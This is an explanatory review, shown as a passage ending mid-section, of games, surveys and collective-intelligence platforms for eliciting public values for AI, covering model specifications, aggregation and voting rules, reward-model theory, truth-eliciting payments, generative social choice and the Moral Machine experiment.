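# Games and collective-intelligence platforms for gathering human values for AI: methods and evidence

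## What is being gathered, and how it can reach an AI system

Value elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people think an AI system should do or give weight to. Over the past decade, companies, universities and non-profit groups have tried it with the public through online games, websites where visitors compare two AI answers, platforms for voting on short statements, surveys, and interviews conducted by an AI. Much of the recent work concerns how chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude should behave where people disagree.

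When someone asks a chatbot "Do you believe in affirmative action?", it has to give an opinion, summarise both sides, refuse or respond in some other way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defines a default as the assistant's best guess at the right behaviour when neither the user nor the business that built the product has stated a preference. Better models still require a choice of defaults. OpenAI argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success has an objective test, but that intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make between values.

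Both companies publish the defaults they have chosen, OpenAI in its Model Spec (short for specification) and Anthropic in its constitution. Each document is a set of principles that the company trains its models to follow. OpenAI (2025) uses the affirmative-action question as an example in the October edition of the Spec. The assistant may say that it has no opinion but can present several perspectives, or it may briefly give the main argument on each side. But if the business running the product has told the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, the correct reply is a plain "no" with reasons, and OpenAI marks the neutral reply as a violation. OpenAI also wants a straight answer where it sees no moral ambiguity, as when a user asks whether tall people should be free to play sports, so someone must also decide which questions count as contested.

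OpenAI kept this default when it rewrote its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced in October 2026 that the company had reorganised the guidance around five values, but according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), objectivity remains one of the firmer rules. Users and businesses can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not guess at one from what it thinks the person wants to hear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* similarly says that Claude should generally avoid unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do, though businesses that build on Claude may change this default.

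Company staff make these choices. OpenAI says that anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, and that a group drawn from many departments approves the final text. Anthropic names one employee, Amanda Askell, as the primary author of its constitution. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that more than a dozen outsiders reviewed the constitution, including a California judge and a Vatican official. One of the reviewers, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, said that Anthropic does not present the document as a constitution "flowing from the governed". Public value elicitation is an attempt to give some members of the public a say in these choices.

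### From answers to a model

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) splits the work into eliciting values from people, reconciling those values into a training target, and training a model on that target. The second step is aggregation, which uses a rule to turn many people's answers into one result, such as a ranking, a set of principles or a score. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops new ways of governing technology, uses "value elicitation" to mean both collecting answers and combining them. Separating the two is useful because the same answers can produce different results under different aggregation rules.

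Choosing a rule for ranking statements by votes means deciding how much weight to give a minority's refusal to support one. Suppose 100 people vote on two statements, and the pattern of their other votes shows a camp of 70 and a camp of 30. Statement A gets 65 votes in the large camp and 3 in the small one, for a total of 68. Statement B gets 40 and 20, for a total of 60. A simple count ranks A first. A "bridging" rule, which favours statements with support across camps, ranks B first, because B has a majority in each camp (57% and 67%) while A has the support of only 10% of the small one.

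The result can then reach a model by several routes.

**Preference data** consists of people's comparisons or rankings of AI answers. A company uses this data to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would score an answer, and then trains its chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Klingefjord and colleagues object that the comparisons usually come from a small set of paid workers, and that it is very hard to trace how any one comparison affected the chatbot's answers.

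**Written principles.** In a method called constitutional AI, a language model judges pairs of answers against a short list of principles, and the company trains on those judgements, so it needs fewer human comparisons. Members of the public can supply the list, as they did in Collective Constitutional AI. However, Klingefjord and colleagues point out that a principle like "The AI should be fun" leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

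**Edits to a specification.** A company can compare public answers with its existing rules and amend the rules where they disagree. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports such an exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. The company adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside.

**Rubrics and evaluations.** A rubric is a list of criteria that a person or another model uses to score a response. Participants in the OpenAI exercise scored ready-made criteria and wrote their own. Public input can also influence what a company tests for. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) describes a pilot in which the Collective Intelligence Project gathered the US public's ranking of AI risks to inform model evaluations and release criteria.

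All of these routes pass through the company. In its 2025 exercise, OpenAI weighed the crowd's preferences against its safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the data could not show, such as large-scale manipulation. It did not take the final proposals back to the participants, so it cannot be sure that the new wording matches what they meant. Even if the public changes a rule, the model may not follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because training lags behind the edits. The Harvard Gazette reports that Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, told the Harvard audience he could not promise that Claude would follow its constitution every time.

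### Collective intelligence and gamification

Collective intelligence is the capacity of a group, given a way of combining contributions, to reach better judgements than its members reach alone. The Collective Intelligence Project uses the phrase more loosely, for the technologies, processes and institutions that help a group form shared goals and work towards them. By this looser definition, a fair vote about chatbot behaviour counts even if the outcome is no wiser than one thoughtful voter's choice. The first definition requires the group to do better, and it is not obvious what "better" means for a question of values.

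Gamification is the use of game elements, such as scores, rounds, duels, rankings or shareable results, in a task that is not a game. It overlaps with collective intelligence on sites that show visitors two AI answers side by side, let them pick one, and combine everyone's picks into a public ranking of models. The duel and the leaderboard come from games, and combining the picks is an attempt to form a group judgement from many individual ones.

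Many projects either use game elements or combine people's answers, but not both. In a statement vote, people mark "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on a list of statements, and the organisers pool the votes without any score or prize. A single-player quiz that ends by naming the philosopher the player most resembles is gamified, but it doesn't combine one player's answers with another's. It would do both if its owner stored and analysed the answers, as the researchers behind the Moral Machine did with their online game about whom a self-driving car should spare.

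Many of these tools use pairwise comparisons, which show two options and ask which is better. Often these are also forced choices, meaning the respondent must pick one of the options and can't answer "neither", "both" or "treat them equally". A pairwise comparison with a "both are bad" button is not a forced choice. A forced choice can also have more than two options, as in a survey question with four possible answers and no "none of these".

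### Reliability, validity and representativeness

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is how well it captures what the researcher wants to measure, in this case what people would endorse as AI behaviour. Representativeness is how closely the respondents resemble the population whose views the researcher wants.

Any one of the three can fail while the other two hold. Suppose a city library plans to put a chatbot on its website and wants to know whether members would like the chatbot to stay neutral on political questions, and that 60% of members would want neutrality if they thought it over.

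The library draws members at random and asks a fair question, but puts it at the end of a forty-item form, where tired people answer carelessly. Sixty in 100 choose neutrality. A week later 12 of those 60 have switched to the other answer, and 12 of the remaining 40 have switched the opposite way. The total is still 60, so the library has the right figure from the right people, but 24 in 100 members have contradicted themselves and the measurement is unreliable. (Strictly, validity survives here only for the group's average. An answer that flips within a week is a poor record of what any one person endorses.)

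Suppose the library now shows a random group of members two sample replies, a neutral one of three lines and an opinionated one of thirty. This week 85 in 100 pick the neutral reply, and the same 85 pick it again next week. The result is steady and comes from the right people, but many of them picked the neutral reply just because it was short, so the result is not a valid measure of how many want neutrality.

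A survey can also mislead because of who was asked, even if the question is clear and the answers are stable and match what each respondent would endorse on reflection. Suppose the library surveys only its debating society, and 80% of the debaters want a chatbot that argues back. That result is accurate for debaters but misleading about the library's members as a whole, and surveying more debaters will not correct it.

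### One question in three formats

According to Andresen, the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project start by asking which decision the exercise should affect, whom to ask, how to phrase the question, and which tools will reach those people. The last two are hard to separate because the tool limits the phrasing. A hypothetical example is the question of whether an assistant should give its own view on a contested policy.

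A game designer would probably turn this into duels. The player sees a request, such as "Should our city ban cars from the centre?", and earns a point for choosing between two replies, one that presents both sides and one that argues for the ban. Thousands of people may play, which shows the designer how often each reply wins. But a player who picks the pro-ban reply may like assistants with opinions or just like car bans. The designer can separate these motives by giving other players a reply that argues against the ban. A view such as "only if I ask for it" is harder to detect because the player has no button for it. The designer would have to think of it beforehand and build duels to test it.

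On a statement-voting platform, participants write the options themselves. One person might propose that the assistant should give its opinion only when the user asks directly, another that it should never take sides in an election, and the rest vote. Participants can therefore add conditions and exceptions, and the organisers can see which ones have support across camps. The drawback is that the statements can be vague. Klingefjord and colleagues question whether everyone who votes for a comment holds the same value, or whether the vote shows that they hold any particular value. For example, two people can agree that an assistant should be unbiased but disagree about whether a given reply on car bans is biased.

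A survey researcher would fix the wording and recruit a quota sample, adding participants until the sample matches the population on chosen traits, such as age and sex. The survey would give the percentage of respondents choosing each option, broken down by group. For 1,000 people drawn at random, the margin of error would be about ±3 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031). This figure is only approximate for a quota sample, because its members are not drawn at random. But respondents choose among options that the researcher wrote, and they usually judge an assistant without reading any of its replies.

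Suppose the opinionated reply wins 55% of the duels, "only when asked" is the most widely supported statement, and 62% of survey respondents choose "stay neutral". These results are consistent, because a person can want neutrality as a general rule, want a straight answer on request, and still prefer the more opinionated of two replies. But a company that ran only the duels would end up with a more opinionated assistant than a company that ran only the survey.

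Mixing formats helps somewhat. In its 2025 exercise, OpenAI asked participants to rank four replies to each request, explain their ranking in their own words and write criteria for a good reply. The company still acknowledges, among other limitations, that its choice of requests shaped the feedback and that participants judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing principles against each other.

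### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied these methods in several ways, and the conclusions they can draw depend on which one they used.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | When a group's combined judgement should beat an individual's, under stated assumptions | Whether real participants meet those assumptions |
| Observation of open websites | What very large numbers of volunteers choose | What the people who never visited would have chosen |
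| Sample surveys | How opinion divides in a population and between groups | Whether respondents would say the same about actual AI replies |
| Controlled experiments | Whether one feature, such as a score, causes answers to change | Whether the effect is as large outside the experiment |
| Repeated measurement | How often people give the same answer again | Whether a steady answer is one they would endorse on reflection |
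| Deployed platforms | Whether a method works with real participants and a real decision at stake | What would have happened without it |
| Tests on models changed by public input | Whether the input altered the model's behaviour | Whether the participants would approve of the result |

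## What theory says about trusting a crowd's judgement of values

The best-known case of a group judging better than its members is a contest to guess the weight of an ox. Around 800 people took part at an English agricultural fair, and the statistician Francis Galton published the results in 1907. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) reports that the median guess (the middle one in order of size) was 1,207 pounds, 0.75% above the true weight of 1,198. The average individual error was far greater.

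Nicolas de Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, applies to majority votes on yes-or-no questions. It assumes that one answer is correct, that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing it, and that voters are independent, so one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%.

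If three voters are each right 60% of the time, the probability that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such voters, adding the probabilities of every outcome with at least 51 correct votes gives about 98%. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

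Independence is hard to achieve, because people who vote on the same question have often read the same news or misread the same ambiguous wording. Suppose the evidence they share is helpful three times in four and misleading otherwise, and each voter has a 70% chance of being right when it helps and a 30% chance when it misleads. Each voter is then right 60% of the time overall (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). But a majority of 101 voters is right only about 75% of the time, and a majority of a million would do no better, because the majority is nearly always right when the evidence helps and nearly always wrong when it misleads.

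Dietrich and List prove a general version of this result. As long as helpful situations are at least as likely as equally misleading ones, larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones, but their accuracy usually levels off somewhere below 100%. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann see a tension between the theorem's premises of competence and independence. For example, discussion can make voters better informed but also gives them the same sources of error. They conclude that the claim that larger groups are more reliable is sound, but that the infallibility of huge groups follows from unjustified premises. How errors spread also matters. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) found that groups of four agreed on a wrong value for longer when errors entered a record that several members could see.

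### Is there anything to be right about?

The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. The ox had a true weight, but it is less clear that there is a correct answer to whether a chatbot should volunteer its opinion on abortion. The 98% is a probability of being correct, and being correct has to mean something other than agreeing with the majority. Dietrich and List assume "an independent fact of the matter" on every issue, and Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems. If there are no such facts about values, a voter's chance of being right is undefined, and adding voters cannot make the group more likely to be right.

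Moral realists reply that there are moral facts, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them. The theorem could then apply in principle, but we would still have to show that ordinary people are right more than half the time on the question at hand, and we have no established answers to check theirs against. Realists also tend to believe that whole societies have been wrong together, for example about slavery. A shared upbringing can lead many people to the same error, much like the misleading evidence in the example above.

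Another view is that the right answer is what people would agree on if they were well informed and had thought the matter through. A quick vote is then a rough guess at where that reflection would end. This view requires less metaphysics, but it only works if people would converge. Suppose that after any amount of thought, 60% would want a neutral assistant and 40% would not. A survey could estimate that split, and a larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but there would be no single right answer for the crowd to find.

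Others aim for fairness instead of accuracy. Dietrich and Spiekermann contrast the outcome-based view of democracy that jury theorems involve with a purely procedural one. On the procedural view, a vote has authority because everyone had an equal say. Including more of the people affected then makes the vote more legitimate without making its result more likely to be true.

Many questions about AI behaviour mix facts and values. Whether an assistant should suggest a helpline every time a user mentions feeling low depends partly on the factual question of whether the suggestion helps. It also depends on a value judgement about how much irritation for many users is worth accepting to help a few. The jury theorem can support a majority vote only on the factual question. On the value question, any aggregation rule has to be justified by how it treats people who disagree.

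### What a pairwise comparison leaves out

Companies that train chatbots on people's choices between two answers usually fit those choices to the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score, u, and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b as

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

The probability that a rater chooses A over B depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A's score is higher by 1 and 88% if it is higher by 2. Training searches for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If 60 out of 100 raters choose A over B, the best-fitting gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41 in A's favour.

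This makes sense for a single rater who is sometimes unsure. With many raters, a 60–40 split looks the same whether all 100 lean slightly towards A or 60 are certain of A and 40 are certain of B. The split also shows nothing about how much is at stake for each person. Suppose that, compared with B, response A benefits 60 people by 1 unit each and costs the other 40 people 5 units each. The vote favours A by 60 to 40, so the model gives A the higher score and the company trains its chatbot towards A. But the total effect of choosing A is 60 × 1 − 40 × 5 = −140. If the 40 had lost only 1 unit each, the total would have been +20 and the votes would have been identical. (Adding up units in this way assumes that one person's unit is worth the same as another's, which many philosophers and economists dispute.)

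Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a more realistic example. A company builds a chatbot to help students apply to college and asks its customers whether they like information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly better for the majority and much worse for the students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the rater's income "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input.

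When there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry model provably puts answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. For example, suppose 60 raters prefer A to B and B to C, while 40 prefer B to C and C to A. B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%, so the model ranks B first, even though most raters prefer A to B.

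| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each rival by 60 to 40, yet B comes first. If the company had left C out, A would have come first. So the ranking of two good answers can depend on which weak answers were in the pool. That isn't always bad, and some people would prefer B here because nobody ranks it last. But a company that uses this method has adopted a particular voting rule, perhaps without knowing it.

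Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the problem goes away if the hidden differences between raters add the same kind of random noise to every answer. The scores then generally rank the answers by average benefit. In general, though, no algorithm can recover that ranking from pooled comparisons alone, however many it has.

Their experiment used a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgements preferred the harmful reply 4% of the time, but one trained on both kinds of judgement, without labels to distinguish them, did so 25% of the time. They then trained a model that estimates a range of scores for each reply. Ranking replies by the low end of that range cut the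 25% figure to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Developers can therefore sometimes detect and use raters' disagreement even if nobody recorded its cause.

How much can a single set of scores cost? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as a ratio, which they call distortion. It is the average benefit of the best available option divided by the average benefit of what the method picks, in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no voting rule can guarantee a ratio below

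(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

where β measures how consistently people choose what is better for them. At β = 5, a person picks a perfect answer over a worthless one 99% of the time, and the formula gives about 2.5. The worst case resembles the Pell Grant example. A small minority benefits greatly from one answer, the majority slightly prefers the others, and the numbers balance so that every comparison comes out even.

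Standard preference training can do much worse than this because developers also keep the new model close to the original one, which can make the ratio grow exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in comparisons, and its ratio never exceeds the formula above. Gölz and colleagues add that public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena fit the same Bradley-Terry model, so the top-ranked chatbot could serve the average user worse than one ranked lower. These are worst cases, and the theorems do not show how often real data come close to them.

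### Why people might exaggerate

One remedy is to ask people how strongly they feel, which would reveal the 5-unit losses in the example with 60 winners and 40 losers. But it would also give everyone a reason to exaggerate.

Suppose five people rate from 0 to 10 how readily an assistant should volunteer its opinions. Their honest answers are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the organisers use the mean, which is 5. If the person who wants 7 reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 5.6, closer to what that person wants. The person who wants 3 can respond by reporting 0, which brings the mean back to 5 but leaves the organisers with two false answers.

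Exaggerating doesn't change the median here, which is 5 with honest answers and stays at 5 when the 7 becomes a 10. The person who wants 7 can move the median only by reporting less than 5, which lowers it further from 7. Dietrich and List prove that the median is immune to this kind of manipulation and that averaging is not. But the median ignores how far anyone is from the middle, so it also discards strong feelings that are sincere.

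Raters can also manipulate the Borda count. In the table above, the 60 people who like A best could pretend to prefer C to B. B's average would fall from 70% to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who rate chatbot answers have the same incentive. Theory shows only that raters have a motive to manipulate the result, so evidence about whether they act on it has to come from the sites where people vote.

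Another difficulty arises when questions depend on one another, as the rules in a model specification often do. For example, three people might vote on whether an assistant should answer medical questions, whether an assistant that answers medical questions should state drug doses, and whether this assistant should state drug doses.

| Voter | Answer medical questions? | If so, state doses? | State doses? |
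|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict each other. Dietrich and List prove that changing the rule cannot remove the problem entirely. Suppose three or more questions are linked in this way, and a rule accepts all consistent answers, treats voters equally, is neutral between the positions when the group splits into two camps, and always gives a consistent result. Under any such rule, a voter can sometimes gain by giving a false answer. Dietrich and List suggest voting on only some of the questions and deriving the other answers. Here, the group would vote on the first two questions and accept the answer to the third that follows. The result then depends on who chooses which questions to vote on.

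### Paying for honest opinions

Some participants don't care about the outcome and click whatever is quickest. An organiser could pay for correct answers to factual questions, but has no correct answer to check an opinion against. Economists and computer scientists have therefore designed payments that depend on how a person's answer relates to other people's.

One such method is peer prediction. Suppose the organiser knows that people who want a neutral assistant expect 70% of others to want one too, while people who do not want one expect only 40%. The organiser turns each participant's answer into a forecast of what another randomly chosen participant will say, and pays according to the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to that other person's actual answer. Someone who wants neutrality and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 ≈ −0.61. Lying would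 produce the 40% forecast and lower the expected score to 0.7 × ln 0.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 ≈ −0.79. Participants can therefore expect to earn more by answering honestly, provided that the others are honest too.

The organiser needs to know those expectations beforehand, which is rarely realistic. The participants in this example could also collude by all agreeing to say "neutral". Each would then score ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36, which is higher than the score for answering honestly.

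In the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each respondent gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer, so the organiser does not need to know in advance what people expect. Answers that are more common than predicted score higher. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares. If 30% of people want the assistant to refuse to give opinions and the average prediction was 20%, that answer scores ln(30/20) ≈ 0.41. If the other 70% chose an answer with an average prediction of 80%, that answer scores ln(70/80) ≈ −0.13. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

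Honesty is a good strategy for scoring well because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who holds a view usually expects it to be more common than other people expect, so the honest answer looks like the one most likely to prove more common than predicted. This argument assumes a large group whose members began with the same beliefs about the population and differ only in what they infer from their own opinions. It also assumes that they want a high score and expect others to be honest. The assumption of shared starting beliefs seems doubtful on polarised topics, where each camp may begin with different beliefs about the public.

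The method has worked in tests where the researchers knew the truth. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports studies in which people were asked which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise these, and paying people by their scores made their answers more truthful.

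Prelec and colleagues later used the same idea to look for correct answers by choosing whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. Many people wrongly say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect most others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outnumbered, so "no" gets more votes than predicted. MIT News reported that this rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote on questions that included state capitals and dermatologists' diagnoses.

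*Surprising Popularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, notes that this rule works even if nobody learns the truth later, so organisers could use it on almost any topic, even the morality of abortion. But the 21.3% figure comes from questions with known answers. On a moral question, an unexpectedly popular answer might reflect insight or just a minority whose size others underestimate. Scoring rules of this kind can give people a reason to state their real opinions, which is useful for any survey of values, but they do not improve the judgement behind those opinions.

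### Several statements in place of one winner

If people would still disagree after reflection, organisers can publish several statements that represent each group in proportion to its size, much as parties win seats in a parliament. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to do this with statements written by a language model. The method requires participants' votes on new statements that they have not seen. Votes are also missing when no language model is used, because participants in a large online discussion cannot read and judge everything that others propose (Grossi, 2026, *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*).

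Suppose five statements are to represent 100 people, so each statement should represent 20. The guarantee, which Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation, is that everyone can be assigned to a statement, 20 people to each, without any group being overlooked. A group is overlooked if it has at least 20 members who would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, and who all rate their own assigned statements below that level.

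The procedure repeatedly picks the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible, assigns it to the 20 who rate it highest, and removes them. If 20 people would all rate some statement X "excellent", at least one of them will be assigned a statement that he or she rates "excellent" or better. This is because all 20 are still available just before the procedure first removes anyone from the group, so it could pick X. The statement it picks must therefore be rated "excellent" or better by everyone assigned to it, including at least one member of the group.

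The proof assumes perfect knowledge of how everyone would rate every possible statement. In practice, Fish and colleagues predicted ratings with OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving it each person's written answers to several questions and their ratings of some example statements. To write new statements, they grouped people with similar views, asked the model for a statement that each group could accept, and kept the candidate with the best predicted ratings. On example statements they had withheld from the model, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. For pairs with different true ratings, the model predicted the right order 87% of the time.

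The researchers tested the whole process in August 2024 on US abortion policy. One sample of 100 US residents supplied the opinions, and a second sample of 100 rated the resulting five statements. The researchers then assigned 20 raters to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of these 100 raters, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two ratings, and only one chose a rating below "well". These ratings are stronger evidence than the model's predictions because they came from people, but choosing the best assignment after seeing the ratings makes any set of statements look better.

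A much simpler method did nearly as well. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the written answers and asked it directly for five statements, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings. The two sets of statements differed somewhat more clearly in how close they came to overlooking a group. The largest group with a complaint had five members for the full procedure and nine for the simple one, and a violation requires 20. The test therefore supports representing opinion with a few statements more strongly than it supports the elaborate procedure for choosing them. Hundreds of people also took part in a pilot of the process on AI behaviour, which asked how far chatbots should adapt to each user. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, report that its five statements faithfully represented US views.

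Boehmer and colleagues also analysed how the language model's errors weaken the guarantee. If its predicted ratings can be wrong by one level, the process may overlook a group whose members rate their assigned statements up to two levels lower than the one they would all accept. If the model finds statements with only half the support of the best possible ones, a group may need to be twice as large to be guaranteed representation. Their improved version of the process beat four simpler methods on drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, but the scores came from GPT-4o, with a different prompt, rather than from the reviewers or residents.

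The main dispute is whether the predictions are good enough. *The Deliberative Deficit (2026)* argues that language models are weak at predicting people's preferences, especially on the contested topics where this approach would be most useful. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives (2026)* found, using simulated voters, that a language model wrote significantly worse common-ground statements when the researchers had not tuned it properly to the population. The abortion test is some evidence against these doubts, but it covered only one familiar topic, and participants had written at length about their views on it.

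Fish and colleagues propose a safeguard for high-stakes decisions. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the model's five, and the organisers would adopt the five only if the votes showed that no overlooked group backed a participant's statement. If they found such a group, they could repeat the process or choose a set of statements that is fair by the votes people actually cast.

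## The Moral Machine: forty million decisions from an online game

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several other universities opened it in June 2016. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Later projects on chatbots share many of the game's features, including pairwise comparisons, forced choices, volunteer players and a result that pools everyone's answers. Other researchers have since asked its questions in a different format and used its data to build a decision rule and to score language models.

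### How the game works

Each dilemma shows two pictures of the same accident. In one the car stays on course, and in the other it swerves. Each outcome kills one group of one to five characters and spares another. The player answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on a picture. There is no button for "treat them equally" or "toss a coin". The 20 possible characters include a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, an elderly man, a homeless person, a criminal, a female doctor, a dog and a cat.

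A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve focus on six attributes, with two dilemmas for each: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. An age dilemma, for example, sets younger characters against the same number of older ones. The software varies three more attributes at random: whether the car must swerve to save a group, whether its members are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The remaining dilemma is completely random.

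The six main attributes allow 1,421,927 combinations of characters, and the other three multiply that number by 18 (2 × 3 × 3), giving about 26 million dilemmas. Players almost never see the same dilemma twice, so measuring how often people would repeat an answer takes a separate kind of study.

After the 13th dilemma, the site shows players which character they spared most and which they sacrificed most. It also compares the weight they gave each of the nine attributes with the average for other players, and lets them share the results on social media. Seeing this summary might change how people play a second session, so Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis using only each player's first completed session. The effects kept the same direction and order.

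### How the researchers measured each preference

The researchers used conjoint analysis, a method in which people choose between options that differ in several ways at once. They inferred from players' choices how much attributes such as age and gender mattered to them. Because the software varies the attributes at random, the influence of the other attributes evens out over many dilemmas when the researchers measure one. Each attribute's average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the difference between how often players spare characters with one value of the attribute (young) and how often they spare those with the other (old), averaged over everything else.

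To illustrate with invented figures, suppose players choosing between young and old characters spare the young 77.5% of the time when the car can do so by staying on course, and 71.5% of the time when it has to swerve.

| Characters | Spared when the car stays on course | Spared when the car swerves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 77.5% | 71.5% | 74.5% |
| Old | 28.5% | 22.5% | 25.5% |
| Average | 53% | 47% | |

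The AMCE for age is 74.5 − 25.5 = 49 percentage points, or 0.49. In the same choices, the effect for staying on course is 53 − 47 = 6 points, or 0.06. Both match the values Awad and colleagues reported.

An AMCE of 0.49 means that players spared the young in about three out of four age dilemmas, not that 49% of players prefer to save the young. The size of the effect depends on the design, in which the young always faced someone older. If half of the dilemmas had set young against young or old against old, each group would necessarily have been spared half of the time in those dilemmas. Overall, the young would have been spared about 62% of the time and the old about 38%, which would have halved the effect to about 0.245. Awad and colleagues expect a similar halving for five of the attributes.

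Like the 60–40 split in the earlier Bradley-Terry example, the AMCE does not show how players differ. An effect of 0.49 could arise if every player spared the young about three times out of four, or if 49% of players always spared the young and the other 51% ignored age, sparing the young half of the time by chance (0.49 × 100% + 0.51 × 50% = 74.5%). The figure alone therefore does not show that most players gave any weight to age.

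### What players preferred

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Players also tended to spare people crossing legally and people of higher status. They had weaker preferences for sparing fit people, women, and pedestrians (over passengers), and for letting the car stay on course.

Awad and colleagues compared these results with rules that a German government commission proposed for automated driving in 2017. The commission put human life above animal life, as players did. But it prohibited any distinction based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the players' strongest preferences.

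Of the players, 492,921 completed an optional survey about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics changed any preference by more than 0.1, and none reversed one. For example, men and women both favoured sparing women, though women did so more strongly.

Countries differed more. The researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, converted each country's nine effects into standardised scores, and had an algorithm group similar countries together. It found three clusters:

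- **Western**, which contains North America and many European countries.
- **Eastern**, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern**, which consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Players in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and stronger preferences for sparing women and fit people.

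Standardised scores show whether a country is above or below average, so they can make a difference in strength look like a disagreement. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) notes that Japan had the weakest preference of all 130 countries for saving the larger group. Yet its AMCE was 0.374, which means players in Japan spared the larger group about 69% of the time.

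Some of the differences correlate with known features of the countries. Players from more economically unequal countries had a stronger preference for high-status characters (a correlation of 0.41), and players from countries culturally closer to the United States tended to answer more like American players. Awad and colleagues take this as a sign that the data are sound. The correlations are good evidence that the answers are not just noise, but they could also appear if the players in every country were unrepresentative in the same way, for example because they were mostly young men.

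### Who played

About 70% of the players who took the survey were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. The researchers used post-stratification to test how much this mattered for the United States. They sorted American players into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, and did the same with US census data. If a cell held 2% of the players but 4% of the population, each answer in it counted double. They dropped the twenty cells that had no players, which together held less than 4% of the population.

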